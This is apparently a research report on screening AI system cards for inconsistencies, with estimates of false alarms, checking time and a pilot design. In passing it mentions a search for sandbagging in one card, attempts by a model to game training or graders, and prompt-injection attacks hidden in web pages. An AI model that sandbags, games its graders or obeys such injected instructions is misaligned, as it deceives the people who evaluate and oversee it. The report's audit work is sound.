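In the first review, Zhu looked at rows that seemed likely to be difficult and a sample for measuring agreement. The results suggested that the model was reliable at identifying what had changed but much less reliable at judging whether the developer had announced it. Zhu accepted the other 466 rows after spot-checking 45 of them and making only one correction.

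Three new runs of the model then disagreed with at least one existing code in 249 rows. Zhu reread these rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier codes, and resolved the remaining differences. Some of the rows that changed had been accepted after the spot check, including the Microsoft row, which had originally counted as fully announced. The low error rate in the small spot check was therefore not enough to show that the rest of the coding was sound.

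The corrections most affected the share of changes that developers had not mentioned at all, which fell from 53% to 30%. The share that developers had not mentioned or had only partly announced fell less, from 67% to 64%. Some corrections reflected more precise rules for borderline cases, which Zhu had settled on before the later review, rather than clear mistakes by the model.

Other models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each coded a sample of 50 commitments, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Both models reached 0.92 for outcomes but only about 0.6 for announcements, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. No person other than Zhu coded any of the commitments, so the study cannot show whether independent human readers would have agreed more.

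Deciding whether a vague sentence in a change log covers a particular change is much like deciding whether "on par" in a system card's summary covers a slightly lower score in its body. Flags that depend on this kind of judgment will probably need a human reader and a written rule for borderline cases. A flag about two different values for the same score should be quicker to settle, once someone has confirmed that both refer to the same test.

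### Generated cards and their sources

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write cards for 48 models on Hugging Face, using each model's technical files and, where available, the accompanying paper. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each section against the cited files, and GPT-5 made the decision when they disagreed.

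The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%), and Toma and colleagues describe these cards as entirely correct. The other 22 averaged 1.41 incorrect sections each, or about 31 in total. In about 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset.

The researchers did not verify the reported errors, because this would have required specialist knowledge and a search through many files. The true number of correct cards could be higher or lower than 26, as the jury may have raised false alarms or missed errors. One juror was the model that had written the cards. In two cases, the jurors reported a missing source only because the researchers had removed or shortened the file to fit the models' limits. Giving a model only part of a system card to screen could cause the same kind of false alarm.

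A related test in the same study did include a human check. Toma and colleagues had a model rearrange the 48 original cards to fit a standard template, and a jury of three models looked for text in the wrong section. Two of the researchers reviewed the 38 sections the jury flagged. They confirmed 28 and rejected 10, so the jury's precision was 74%. The jurors had often applied the template's section descriptions too strictly. The researchers did not review the sections the jury passed, so its recall is unknown.

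The check of generated cards also revealed conflicts between sources. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the paper describes an input with 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file specifies 128. The paper is older than this version of the model, so both numbers can be right. For the language model BLOOM, the paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens, but the configuration file gives 250,880. This came close to a consistency check, although the jury was comparing separate documents.

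### The closest existing screen

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* introduces VeriSpec, the nearest equivalent to a consistency screen for system cards. VeriSpec looks for conflicting principles in OpenAI's Model Spec. It reported 13 conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed 5 by hand. Its precision of 38.5% was higher than that of the five other methods they tested. Finding the five confirmed conflicts cost about $56, or $11.12 each.

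VeriSpec divides the document into 405 rules and attaches the examples and exceptions needed to understand each one. It sorts related rules into 32 groups, and a language model then looks for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, the model must describe a situation in which two rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the attached context resolves the problem. In one confirmed case, a user asks only for comments on faulty code, and no response can satisfy both the rule against making changes the user did not request and the rule that code should run without syntax errors.

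Grouping would matter even more for a system card. The 405 rules form more than 80,000 possible pairs, while a card with 2,000 statements would have about two million. Most pairs would concern unrelated tests, so a screen could first group statements by model and test. VeriSpec's developers also had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones, because commercial models often refused to analyse the original text in depth. A screen of system cards might need to do the same, but it would have to give each model a different invented name so that it could still detect a score credited to the wrong model.

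The papers on AI developers' documents also contain internal inconsistencies. Mamirov and colleagues write that their framework has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and the body 101,955. The same paper reports 555 benchmarks before the removal of duplicates and 635 after. For one revision of Google DeepMind's framework, a table in *Silent Revision* lists 17 weakened and 7 strengthened commitments, which makes 24, while another table gives a total of 23. Toma and colleagues refer to 22 cards with errors in the text of their paper and 21 in a caption. None of these slips seems to affect a main conclusion, and a reader can find each one by comparing numbers within a single paper. No published project appears to have run this kind of check on system cards in bulk, although people have found errors in single cards.

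## 2025 and 2026: errors found in system cards, and which a screen can catch

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One reader noticed that a bar chart on page 97 had the caption "Dishonesty rate" and showed Mythos Preview with the highest value, 80.0%, although the title and context suggested that the chart measured honesty. The reader uploaded the PDF and asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether there were any issues in the plots. It listed this chart first and also flagged one on page 99, whose caption implied that Mythos Preview hallucinated more than any other model.

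### The two Mythos Preview charts

The first chart is from a test that asks models about things that don't exist, such as invented theories. Each question has two forms. One asks directly whether the thing exists, and the other assumes it does and asks, for example, how people apply it. Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it rejects the premise in the first form but accepts it in the second. Below the chart, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to object to false premises, but if the caption were right, Mythos Preview would be the least honest of the five models.

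The second chart covers 500 requests that need a missing tool, such as a file reader, and 500 that lack necessary context, such as an attachment. A model hallucinates if it invents a result instead of honestly pointing out the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent online summary of the card, lists 84.8% and 93.8% for Mythos Preview and treats them as rates of answers without hallucinations.

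Two sentences in the card support the reading that the bars show how often the models did not hallucinate. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. It adds that the rate for Opus 4.6 is unusually high because the company had selected prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate, yet the Opus 4.6 bar for missing tools is at only 26.0%.

The captions are therefore almost certainly wrong, though only Anthropic can confirm this from its data. The card's April 8 corrected version still has both captions, and neither is in its list of changes. Anthropic reportedly corrected the card again on April 14, but it is unclear whether those corrections included the charts.

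In this case, a general request led Opus 4.6 to a real chart error in a document of more than 240 pages, a combination that none of the planted-error tests covered. The case does not show how reliable such a check is, and nobody can calculate its precision because the reader did not report how many other problems the model listed or how many were real.

The test was also not blind, because the reader had already noticed the first chart and then asked only about plots. If Opus 4.6 had missed the chart, the reader might never have written about it. A blind test would give the model the same request for many cards, including some without known errors, and have people judge every flag without knowing which errors others had already found. The reader acknowledged that sorting through false alarms can be a chore, and recommended asking the model to rank its findings and checking the top three.

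### Corrections in published changelogs

Changelogs are a better source of confirmed errors, because the developer has accepted that something was wrong. When Anthropic revises a card, it puts a dated list of changes at the front. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, it corrected a footnote that named the wrong first author for a paper. In the Opus 4.8 card, it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the section on multi-agent tests. It also corrected the results of a coding test in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The longest of these lists, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has ten entries from June 11 and June 25, 2026.

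The table sorts twelve corrections from these four cards and the Mythos Preview card by what a checker would need in order to find each error. It leaves out five entries that neither corrected a false statement nor added a missing one: a renaming for clarity, a spelling standardisation, formatting changes, a broken link, and an update after Anthropic changed how some safeguards work.

| Card | What Anthropic corrected | What a checker would need |
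|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Alignment risk in the summary, from "low" to "very low" | The card alone |
| Fable 5 | The description of the results in one figure | Probably the card alone |
| Fable 5 | "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections | Probably the card alone |
| Mythos Preview | Two typos in model names | Probably the card alone |
| Mythos Preview | Findings by Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model's welfare | Another source: the latest version of Eleos's report |
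| Sonnet 4.5 | The first author of a paper | Another source: the paper |
| Claude 4 | Results of a coding test | Another source: a later Anthropic document |
| Mythos Preview | A quotation credited to the wrong model | The developer's records |
| Fable 5 | Missing credit for an outside group's work on a virology test | The developer's records |
| Fable 5 | The effort setting that gave the best result on Vending-Bench | The developer's records, unless the card has results for each setting |
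| Fable 5 | A grading change that was not yet part of the published BenchCAD runs | The developer's records |
| Opus 4.8 | The token limit in a multi-agent test | The developer's records, unless another passage gives the budget |

Four of the twelve errors were probably detectable from the card alone, three by comparison with another source, and five only from the developer's records. These counts are uncertain because the entries are short. The number detectable from the card alone could be as low as one, the error in the first row, because Anthropic does not explain what was wrong with the description of the figure or which model names it had mistyped. It could be as high as six if the effort setting and the token limit contradicted other passages.

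The clear-cut error is in one of the card's main conclusions. Anthropic rated alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a model's own misaligned actions, as "low" in the executive summary and as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" in the body. The wrong rating stayed in the summary until June 25, sixteen days after release, despite the corrections of June 11.

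Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different levels, so this is more than loose wording. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it rated alignment risk "low" instead of "very low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, as it had discussed in its August risk report. For sixteen days in June, the summary of the Fable 5 card therefore gave a rating that Anthropic did not adopt until August.

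A screen that compared documents could catch errors like the wrong coding results. Anthropic had published the correct numbers on August 5, 2025, in an addendum for Opus 4.1, so the numbers in the two documents differed until the company fixed the older card. However, such a screen would also flag scores that differ for good reasons.

Errors in the last group would look normal to an outside reader, who can't tell from a quotation itself that it came from Opus 4.6 and not from Mythos Preview. The error in GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, which OpenAI later corrected, probably belongs to this group too.

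The same limit applies to some statements about safety measures. Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, and three days later clarified a passage about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. This correction would matter more to readers who rely on that monitoring than a wrong token limit would, but a screen could have prompted it only if another passage had described the narrower test.

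### Errors that changelogs leave out

A changelog includes only the errors that someone noticed and the developer chose to announce. One entry can cover several mistakes, such as the wrong model name on figures in three sections. The dated corrections to the three 2026 cards in the table all came within sixteen days of release, when a card probably gets most of its readers. Mistakes that nobody notices in those weeks may stay in the card permanently.

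The mix of errors in changelogs is probably skewed too. Developers can notice mistakes in their own records that no outsider could find, while an internal inconsistency may go unnoticed until someone compares two distant passages. The share of changelog errors that a screen could have caught is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all errors it would catch.

Even a few passages from these cards contain inconsistencies that are not listed in the changelogs. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes a search for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the twenty with the most suspicious scores. Anthropic sorts these twenty into eight categories of 4, 2, 4, 5, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 21. One transcript may belong in two categories, or one of the counts may be wrong.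 The discrepancy does not affect Anthropic's finding that one transcript showed possible sandbagging, but a program that checks whether parts add up to their total would flag it.

In another example, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card as the same model with "more permissive safeguards" for biology and cybersecurity. Ten pages later, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The second phrase may refer only to the version used in tests, but as written the two descriptions conflict. A checker has to understand the sentences to find this conflict, because it involves no arithmetic.

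Changelogs can also contain errors. According to the June 25 entry, the corrected BenchCAD description is in Section 8.15.4 of the Fable 5 card. But the table of contents lists BenchCAD under Section 8.16.4, and Section 8.15.4 covers the methods of the multi-agent tests, so the section number in the changelog is probably wrong.

Other apparent inconsistencies have an innocent explanation. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic tested how often attackers could manipulate a model through instructions hidden in web pages. The company used 129 test environments, and a table gives 16 percentages for the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded. Fourteen of these are possible shares of 129, but 74.2% and 10.8% are not:

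95 / 129 = 73.6% and 96 / 129 = 74.4%

13 / 129 = 10.1% and 14 / 129 = 10.9%

A check like the GRIM test would flag both numbers. But Anthropic explains above the table that it counts only the attacks the model viewed. If a model never reached the attack in one environment, the denominator would be 128, and 95 of 128 is 74.2%. The flag is therefore probably a false alarm, but a person can recognise that only by reading the explanation.

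### Reviews by Anthropic's own models

Anthropic already has its models review parts of its cards before publication. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section, access to many of its internal Slack channels, and the ability to direct other agents. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented the company's internal findings or left out important concerns.

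In the published review, Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements, but it suggested some changes. For example, Anthropic had concluded that the model's speculation about how graders would score it did not affect its behavior. The review recommended acknowledging more clearly that no test specifically looked for attempts to game training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements of such attempts would be desirable. The review also advised Anthropic to confirm that one claim about late training transcripts held for the released version of the model.

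For this review, Anthropic asked for an assessment of high-level considerations, "as opposed to searching for minor typos or mistakes". The alignment section takes up 73 of the card's 246 pages, and the wrong token limit was in a later section.

The reviewer was also less independent than a fresh reader would be. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid discussions of previous reviews, because without that instruction Claude found the review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. However, with access to the right internal records, a model could notice errors that no outside screen could, such as a misattributed quotation or a grading change that had not yet taken effect.

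The contents lists of Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 include a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". The Mythos Preview card's contents list does not, and both suspect captions are in that card's alignment section. In the Fable 5 card, none of the corrections that name a section concern the alignment section, which Claude had reviewed. This is only weak evidence that the reviews prevent errors, because many of those corrections concern benchmark results, most of which are in another section.

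Neither Anthropic nor any other developer appears to have described using a model to search a whole system card for inconsistencies before release.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic also had a model review its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Mythos 5 began it by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model.

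In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its own review that the August report, despite the earlier review, had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, METR also estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

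A screen for internal inconsistencies could easily have missed this, because a report can understate something consistently. Anthropic makes a similar claim in the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, published between the August report and METR's review. It writes that the model's ability to speed up the company's research is in line with current trends, and that METR's testing before release was consistent with its assessment that the risk was low. These statements do not contradict each other, so a checker would have no reason to flag them.

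METR's estimate is for October, so it does not prove that the September claim was wrong when Anthropic published it. Outside readers cannot settle the question by comparing the documents, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing that evidence could speed up other developers.

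## False alarms and checking time if every system card were screened

Nobody appears to have measured how often a consistency check on system cards raises false alarms. The closest measurements come from research papers and from OpenAI's Model Spec. The estimates below of how long routine screening would take therefore rest partly on assumptions. The most important is that a person needs ten minutes to settle one flag, which no study has timed on system cards.

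### A screening pipeline

A routine screen could combine methods that researchers have already tried separately:

1. Save a dated copy of the card and extract its text, tables and charts, with a page number for each item.
2. Link repeated numbers. For every score, record the model, test, measure, settings and unit, so that later steps compare like with like.
3. Recompute in code whatever follows from other printed figures, such as totals, differences and pass rates.
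4. Let a language model judge the rest, mainly claims made in words. It must quote both of the passages that seem to conflict.
5. Run a second pass, in which another model rereads those passages, searches the card for an explanation, and removes duplicates and apparent false alarms.
6. Rank the remaining flags by consequence, so that a conflict about a risk rating comes before a wrong section number.
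7. Have a person decide whether each flag is a real error, a false alarm or unclear.

The instructions given to the model in the fourth step can greatly change how much a person has to check. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* reports 221 candidates when the model was simply asked for conflicts, but only 13 from the same groups of rules with VeriSpec's stricter instructions. At ten minutes per candidate, a person would need about 37 hours to check the first list and about two hours to check the second.

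The researchers also tried giving the model the whole specification at once. A single prompt produced 16 candidate errors and a coding agent produced 9, but none were real. Claude Opus 4.6 found a wrong caption in the Mythos Preview card when a reader uploaded the whole PDF. Checking a whole document at once can therefore work, but it is a weak basis for routine use.

Refusals are a practical problem because system cards have long chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content blocked most of the same researchers' requests to Claude Fable 5.1. A pipeline would therefore need a fallback model. It should also log every passage that every model refused, so that nobody assumes the passage was checked and had no errors.

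Ranking errors by severity is harder to automate than checking arithmetic. Skepthical, the reviewing system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, uses a fixed rule to set the severity of a numerical error from the kind of check and the size of the discrepancy. Size is a poor guide to severity in a system card. The most consequential correction in Anthropic's changelogs changed the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" and involved no numbers. A ranking for system cards would have to start with the subject of each statement, placing risk ratings and threshold decisions at the top.

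### Causes of false alarms

Two recent OpenAI cards contain examples of most of the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. One table gives scores on four versions of HealthBench, adjusted for the length of the answers because longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI describes the adjustment, which amounts to this formula:

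adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length − 2,000) / 500

The table gives the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length for 16 combinations of model and test, so a program can recompute every adjusted score. Thirteen match, and three are off by 0.1. For Luna on HealthBench Hard, where the penalty is 3.92 points, the calculation is:

24.9 − 3.92 × (1,523 − 2,000) / 500 = 28.64

The result rounds to 28.6, but the table has 28.7. The raw score of 24.9 is also rounded, though, and could be almost 24.95, which would give 28.69. Rounding also explains the other two mismatches. A program that ignored rounding would wrongly flag 3 of 16 correct scores, a false-positive rate of 19%. Allowing for it would eliminate all three false alarms.

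OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has a similar case. According to the text, the model gained 0.03 points on HealthBench Consensus, but the table shows a rise from 94.6 to 94.7. Unrounded scores of 94.63 and 94.66 would fit both.

Other false alarms come from results that a developer left out of a calculation. The August card has a table of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. Sol passed ten and failed two, and the remaining one is marked "n/a". OpenAI gives a combined pass rate of 83.3%, which is ten out of twelve. A program that divided by the number of rows would get 76.9% and wrongly flag the published rate.

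In the biology chapter of the same card, OpenAI writes that 0 out of 2 tests exceeded its thresholds for "Critical" capability, the highest risk level in its safety framework. The table below lists three such tests. Several pages later, OpenAI explains that it skipped the third because the first two results had already decided the outcome under a majority rule. A model that read only the paragraph and the table would report a conflict. The second pass can remove this flag if it searches the rest of the chapter.

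A checker can raise a false alarm if it compares scores from different test settings or model versions. OpenAI ran the safety tests in the August card at the models' lowest reasoning settings and the capability tests at maximum effort. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers two models, because the July version remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a test of refusals for severe biology prompts, the July version scored 0.943 and the August version 0.954. A pipeline that recorded the name without the month could flag these two correct scores as inconsistent.

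Comparisons between cards are even riskier. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In May it recomputed the HealthBench scores of older models with an updated version of the test. It also merged the categories "hate" and "harassment" and renamed "violence" to "gore". A screen that matched categories by name would fail to match "violence" with "gore" and would compare the old "hate" category with a broader new one.

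Comparing cards can still reveal likely errors. Both cards use 22.1% as a human baseline for a virology test, but OpenAI calls it the experts' median in May and their mean in August. The 54% baseline for a test of laboratory protocols is a "consensus" score in May and the 80th percentile of experts in August. At least some of these labels are probably wrong, but a program that compared only numbers would miss the discrepancies because the numbers match.

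Charts cause false alarms when a model misreads the height of a bar or reads the wrong bar. In the August card, the results of most biology tests appear only in charts, beside a sentence on whether the models exceeded a threshold. For one multiple-choice test, OpenAI reports both the original scores and scores that count refusals as correct. Both new models exceed the 80% threshold when refusals count as correct, and Luna has the highest score at 82.97%. A checker that read the bar for the original score might wrongly dispute the conclusion. Flags based on charts should include an image of the chart so that a person can check the reading in seconds.

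Errors in extracting content from the file also cause false alarms. They were a common cause for Bianchi and colleagues, who sampled only single-column papers partly to reduce them. System cards have wide tables and many charts, which may also convert badly.

Formatting changes can also make a revised card look very different from the old one. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record on a website that tracks changes to company policies, lists 251 modified sentences in one July update. Many involved only spacing, punctuation or page breaks. The substantive change was a new changelog with an entry about BrowseComp, a web-search test. A person who spent one minute on each modified sentence would need more than four hours to check them all. After a revision, a pipeline should compare the numbers and claims extracted from the two versions, and keep earlier decisions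 about flags whose passages have not changed in substance.

Some flags will stay unresolved even after a careful check. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 97.06% on a set of 63 hacking challenges. No whole number of solved challenges gives that percentage, since 61 of 63 is 96.83% and 62 of 63 is 98.41%. The score does match 33 of 34, and OpenAI ran 34 challenges in the next test, CVE-Bench, so it may have been listed under the wrong test. But it could also be an average over several attempts, such as 1,223 successes in 20 attempts at each of the 63 challenges. An outside reader cannot tell which explanation is right without more detail from OpenAI.

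### An estimate for arithmetic checks

Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes 1,000 arithmetic checks on a long card, 5 of the checked items are wrong, and it finds 90% of those, or 4.5 errors on average. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also flags about 20 of the 995 correct items, so 18% of its flags are real errors. With a rate of 0.2%, it flags only about 2 correct items, and that share rises to 69%.

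The table changes the number of errors and the recall. "Flags" includes both real errors and false alarms.

| Errors among 1,000 items | Recall | Flags at a 2% false-positive rate | Precision | Flags at a 0.2% false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 24 | 18% | 6 | 69% |
| 1 | 90% | 21 | 4% | 3 | 31% |
| 20 | 90% | 38 | 48% | 20 | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 23 | 13% | 5 | 60% |

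Precision varies from 4% to 90%, but even the longest list of flags takes just over six hours to check at ten minutes per flag. The first row takes about four hours in one case and about one hour in the other. At 18% precision, a human checker spends less than an hour for each real error found.

The number of checks matters more. If the program linked numbers loosely and made 10,000 comparisons on the same card, with the same 5 errors, a false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 200 false alarms. Precision would fall to 2%, and a person would need 34 hours to check the flags. Accurate linking therefore saves more time than better calculation.

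The realistic false-positive rate is unclear. The HealthBench table shows that the rate can be far above 2% when a program doesn't allow for rounding. With that allowance, the same program raised no false alarms on the table's 16 scores, but 16 checks are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 10%.

### An estimate for language models

The best starting point for estimating flags from language models is Skepthical's output on papers without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers (197 pages, or 0.54 flags per page) and 99 flags on 15 machine learning papers (164 pages, or 0.60 flags per page). At these rates, a 300-page system card would produce about 160 to 180 flags, which would take 27 to 30 hours to check.

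Zubeldia and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 produced 131 flags on the machine learning papers with the one-sentence prompt and 69 with the 978-line prompt, which gives a wider range.

| Checker and papers | Flags per page | Flags in 300 pages | Hours at ten minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt, machine learning | 0.42 | 126 | 21 |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 0.54 | 161 | 27 |
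| Skepthical, machine learning | 0.60 | 181 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt, machine learning | 0.80 | 240 | 40 |

The time needed to review each flag matters at least as much as the choice of checker. Reviewing Skepthical's output would take 13 to 15 hours at five minutes per flag and 54 to 60 hours at twenty.

These figures assume that flags increase with the number of pages, which may be wrong. Skepthical raised about seven flags per paper in both fields, even though the astrophysics papers were a fifth longer. A model may tend to report a certain number of problems per document, whatever its length. If so, a single pass over a 300-page card might produce far fewer than 160 flags and miss many errors. The estimate applies best if the pipeline reads the card in sections about as long as a paper.

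Many of Skepthical's flags concern citations or mathematics, which take up less space in a system card. But cards repeat results in summaries, tables and charts, so a consistency check has more to compare. The flag counts also leave out tentative remarks, so a person going through the full output would have more to read.

The share of false alarms is even less certain than the number of flags. Between 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's flags were judged clearly false, which would mean five to seven in a 300-page card, but no person checked those judgments. Human reviewers in the study by Bianchi and colleagues found that 17% of flags were false, which would mean about 30 per card. VeriSpec was stricter about what it reported, but 8 of its 13 flags were wrong. At that rate, about 100 of the 160 to 180 flags would be false, though a method that strict would probably raise fewer flags.

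### Minor errors

Real errors that do not matter may take up more time than false alarms. Of the 316 flags that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed, 53 were false, 177 identified real but minor mistakes, and 86 identified substantive ones. If the same proportions applied to 170 flags in a system card, the time would divide as follows:

| Result of the check | Flags | Hours at ten minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|
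| False alarm | 29 | 5 |
| Real but minor | 95 | 16 |
| Real and substantive | 46 | 8 |

Checking minor errors would take more than three times as long as checking false alarms. The share of minor errors could be higher in practice, because every paper in that sample had at least one flag that the checker considered potentially substantive.

This assumes that both kinds of flag take equally long to check. Many minor errors are obvious. In the August card, the description of the attack scenario "Leaked Token" ends with a sentence that is also the full description of another scenario, apparently a pasting mistake. Dismissing the flag about the skipped biology test takes longer, because a person has to find an explanation several pages away. If minor errors took three minutes each and false alarms fifteen, the minor errors would take five hours in total and the false alarms seven.

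Ranking the flags can save much of this time. In the same study, someone who read only the flags that the checker had labelled substantive would have found 62 of the 86 substantive mistakes it caught, or 72%. They would have read 76 confirmed mistakes and up to 53 false alarms (the study does not report how many false alarms had that label). For a 300-page card, this would cut the checking time from 28 hours to between 7 and 12. The lower-ranked flags are still worth at least skimming, because they include the other substantive mistakes and because the human reviewers sometimes disagreed about which mistakes were substantive.

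### The cards of one year

There seems to be no complete count of the system cards published in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI alone published more than a dozen, and the cards vary so much in length that the number of pages matters more than the number of cards. The cards for Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 total 865 pages. At Skepthical's rates, screening them would produce about 470 to 520 flags, which would take about 78 to 87 hours to check.

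The estimate for a whole year depends on two more guesses, the number of cards and their average length. The table uses 0.57 flags per page, the midpoint of Skepthical's two rates.

| Assumed cards | Assumed average length | Flags | Hours at ten minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 pages | 570 | 95 |
| 40 | 100 pages | 2,280 | 380 |
| 80 | 150 pages | 6,840 | 1,140 |

Even the highest of these totals is less than a year's work for one full-time employee. The arithmetic checks would add little, perhaps one to four hours for each long card. Having two independent reviewers check each flag would double the time, and rechecking revised cards would add more.

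Computing would cost much less than human checking. Skepthical cost an average of $2.41 per paper, or about 20 cents a page for papers that averaged 12 pages. At that rate, screening the 4,000 pages in the middle row would cost about $800. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 380 hours of human checking would cost $19,000.

Timing may be the main difficulty. Developers often publish a card on the day they release a model, and the corrections in Anthropic's recent changelogs all came within sixteen days. One person could check 170 flags in about four working days, which is fast enough for one card. If three long cards appeared in the same week, that person would need about two and a half weeks.

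### Settling one pair of flags

The paper on Evaluation Cards, a project that collects AI test results in one format, shows what settling a flag involves. In the abstract, Reuel and colleagues report 101,843 results and 10 stakeholder interviews. In the body, they report 101,955 results and 12 interviewees. A checker would probably raise two similar flags, one for each mismatch.

The first is almost certainly a real error. Both passages describe the same collection of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, so they should give the same total number of results. An online guide from the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, gives 101,955 for June 2026. The abstract probably has an older count, from before 112 more results were added. The error is minor, since it changes the total by about 0.1%.

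An outside source can also raise a new question while answering an old one. The guide lists 31 reporting organisations and the paper has 30, yet the total number of results is the same. An organisation that joined later should have added results, so the two pages may count organisations differently.

The second flag is less clear because the number of interviews can differ from the number of people interviewed. Reuel and colleagues refer to participants by codes, P1 to P5 for policy and T1 to T7 for technical roles, which makes 12 people. Ten interviews could cover 12 people if two of the interviews had two participants each. The researchers may also have drawn up their list of reporting items after ten interviews and held two more later, while refining the platform. Or the abstract may be out of date here too, which the first error makes more likely. Until Reuel and colleagues clarify this,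 the right label is "unclear".

A newer version of the paper could have resolved both flags, so a person should check for one before reporting them. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for Reuel and colleagues' paper still showed the abstract with 101,843 results and 10 interviews.

A pipeline that recorded units could have distinguished the two flags in advance. The first pair uses "results" in both places, but the second compares a number of interviews with a number of people. Ranking flags with mismatched units lower would put the real error first.

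### A pilot study

A pilot on about 20 cards could replace most of the assumptions above with measurements. The sample should include short and long cards from several developers, and the researchers should finalize the pipeline's prompts before they see any results. No single method can measure everything, so the pilot would need three parts.

The first part would use planted errors to measure recall. Researchers could put five errors into a copy of each card, 100 in all. These would cover the types that matter in system cards, including wrong bars in charts and results under the wrong model name. If the pipeline found 80 of the 100, the estimated recall would be 80%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted a planted edit only if the original text occurred exactly once in the paper's source file and the altered file still compiled. Developers do not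 usually publish the source files of their cards, so researchers would have to edit the PDF or web page and redraw some charts.

The second part would test whether the pipeline flags errors that developers have since corrected, by running it on the version of each card from before the correction. The Fable 5 card from before June 25, which gives two different ratings of alignment risk, is an obvious test case. Finding old versions may take some effort, but tracking sites such as ConductAtlas, which captured the Sonnet 5 card on both July 8 and July 14, can help. The pipeline should use models whose training data ends before the correction, because later models might have been trained on the answer. Only about a third of the corrections in Anthropic's changelogs concern errors that were probably detectable from the card alone, so this part would provide examples of natural errors, but too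 few for a reliable rate.

The third part would measure precision and checking time on unaltered cards. Two people would independently judge a random sample of 400 flags and then discuss their disagreements, as the researchers did for VeriSpec. They would also record how long each flag takes and whether the error matters. At ten minutes per flag, this would take them 133 hours in total. If precision were 80%, the uncertainty would be about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because flags from the same card tend to be right or wrong together.

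The reviewers make mistakes too, and the pilot should measure them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing human checkers on new cases that others have already settled independently, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection. For the pilot, researchers could mix the real flags with invented ones, some about planted errors and some about passages that they know to be consistent. The reviewers would not know which were which. The paper combines the two rates in one measure from signal detection theory:

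d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who confirmed 90% of the planted errors and wrongly confirmed 5% of the consistent passages would have a d′ of about 2.9, while one who confirmed both at the same rate would have a d′ of zero.

Showing that the arithmetic checks have a false-positive rate below 0.2% takes a large sample. If the program raised no false alarms on 1,500 correct items, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was that low, assuming the items were independent. This takes less work than it sounds, because an item the program passes cannot be a false alarm, so people only need to look at the items it flags.

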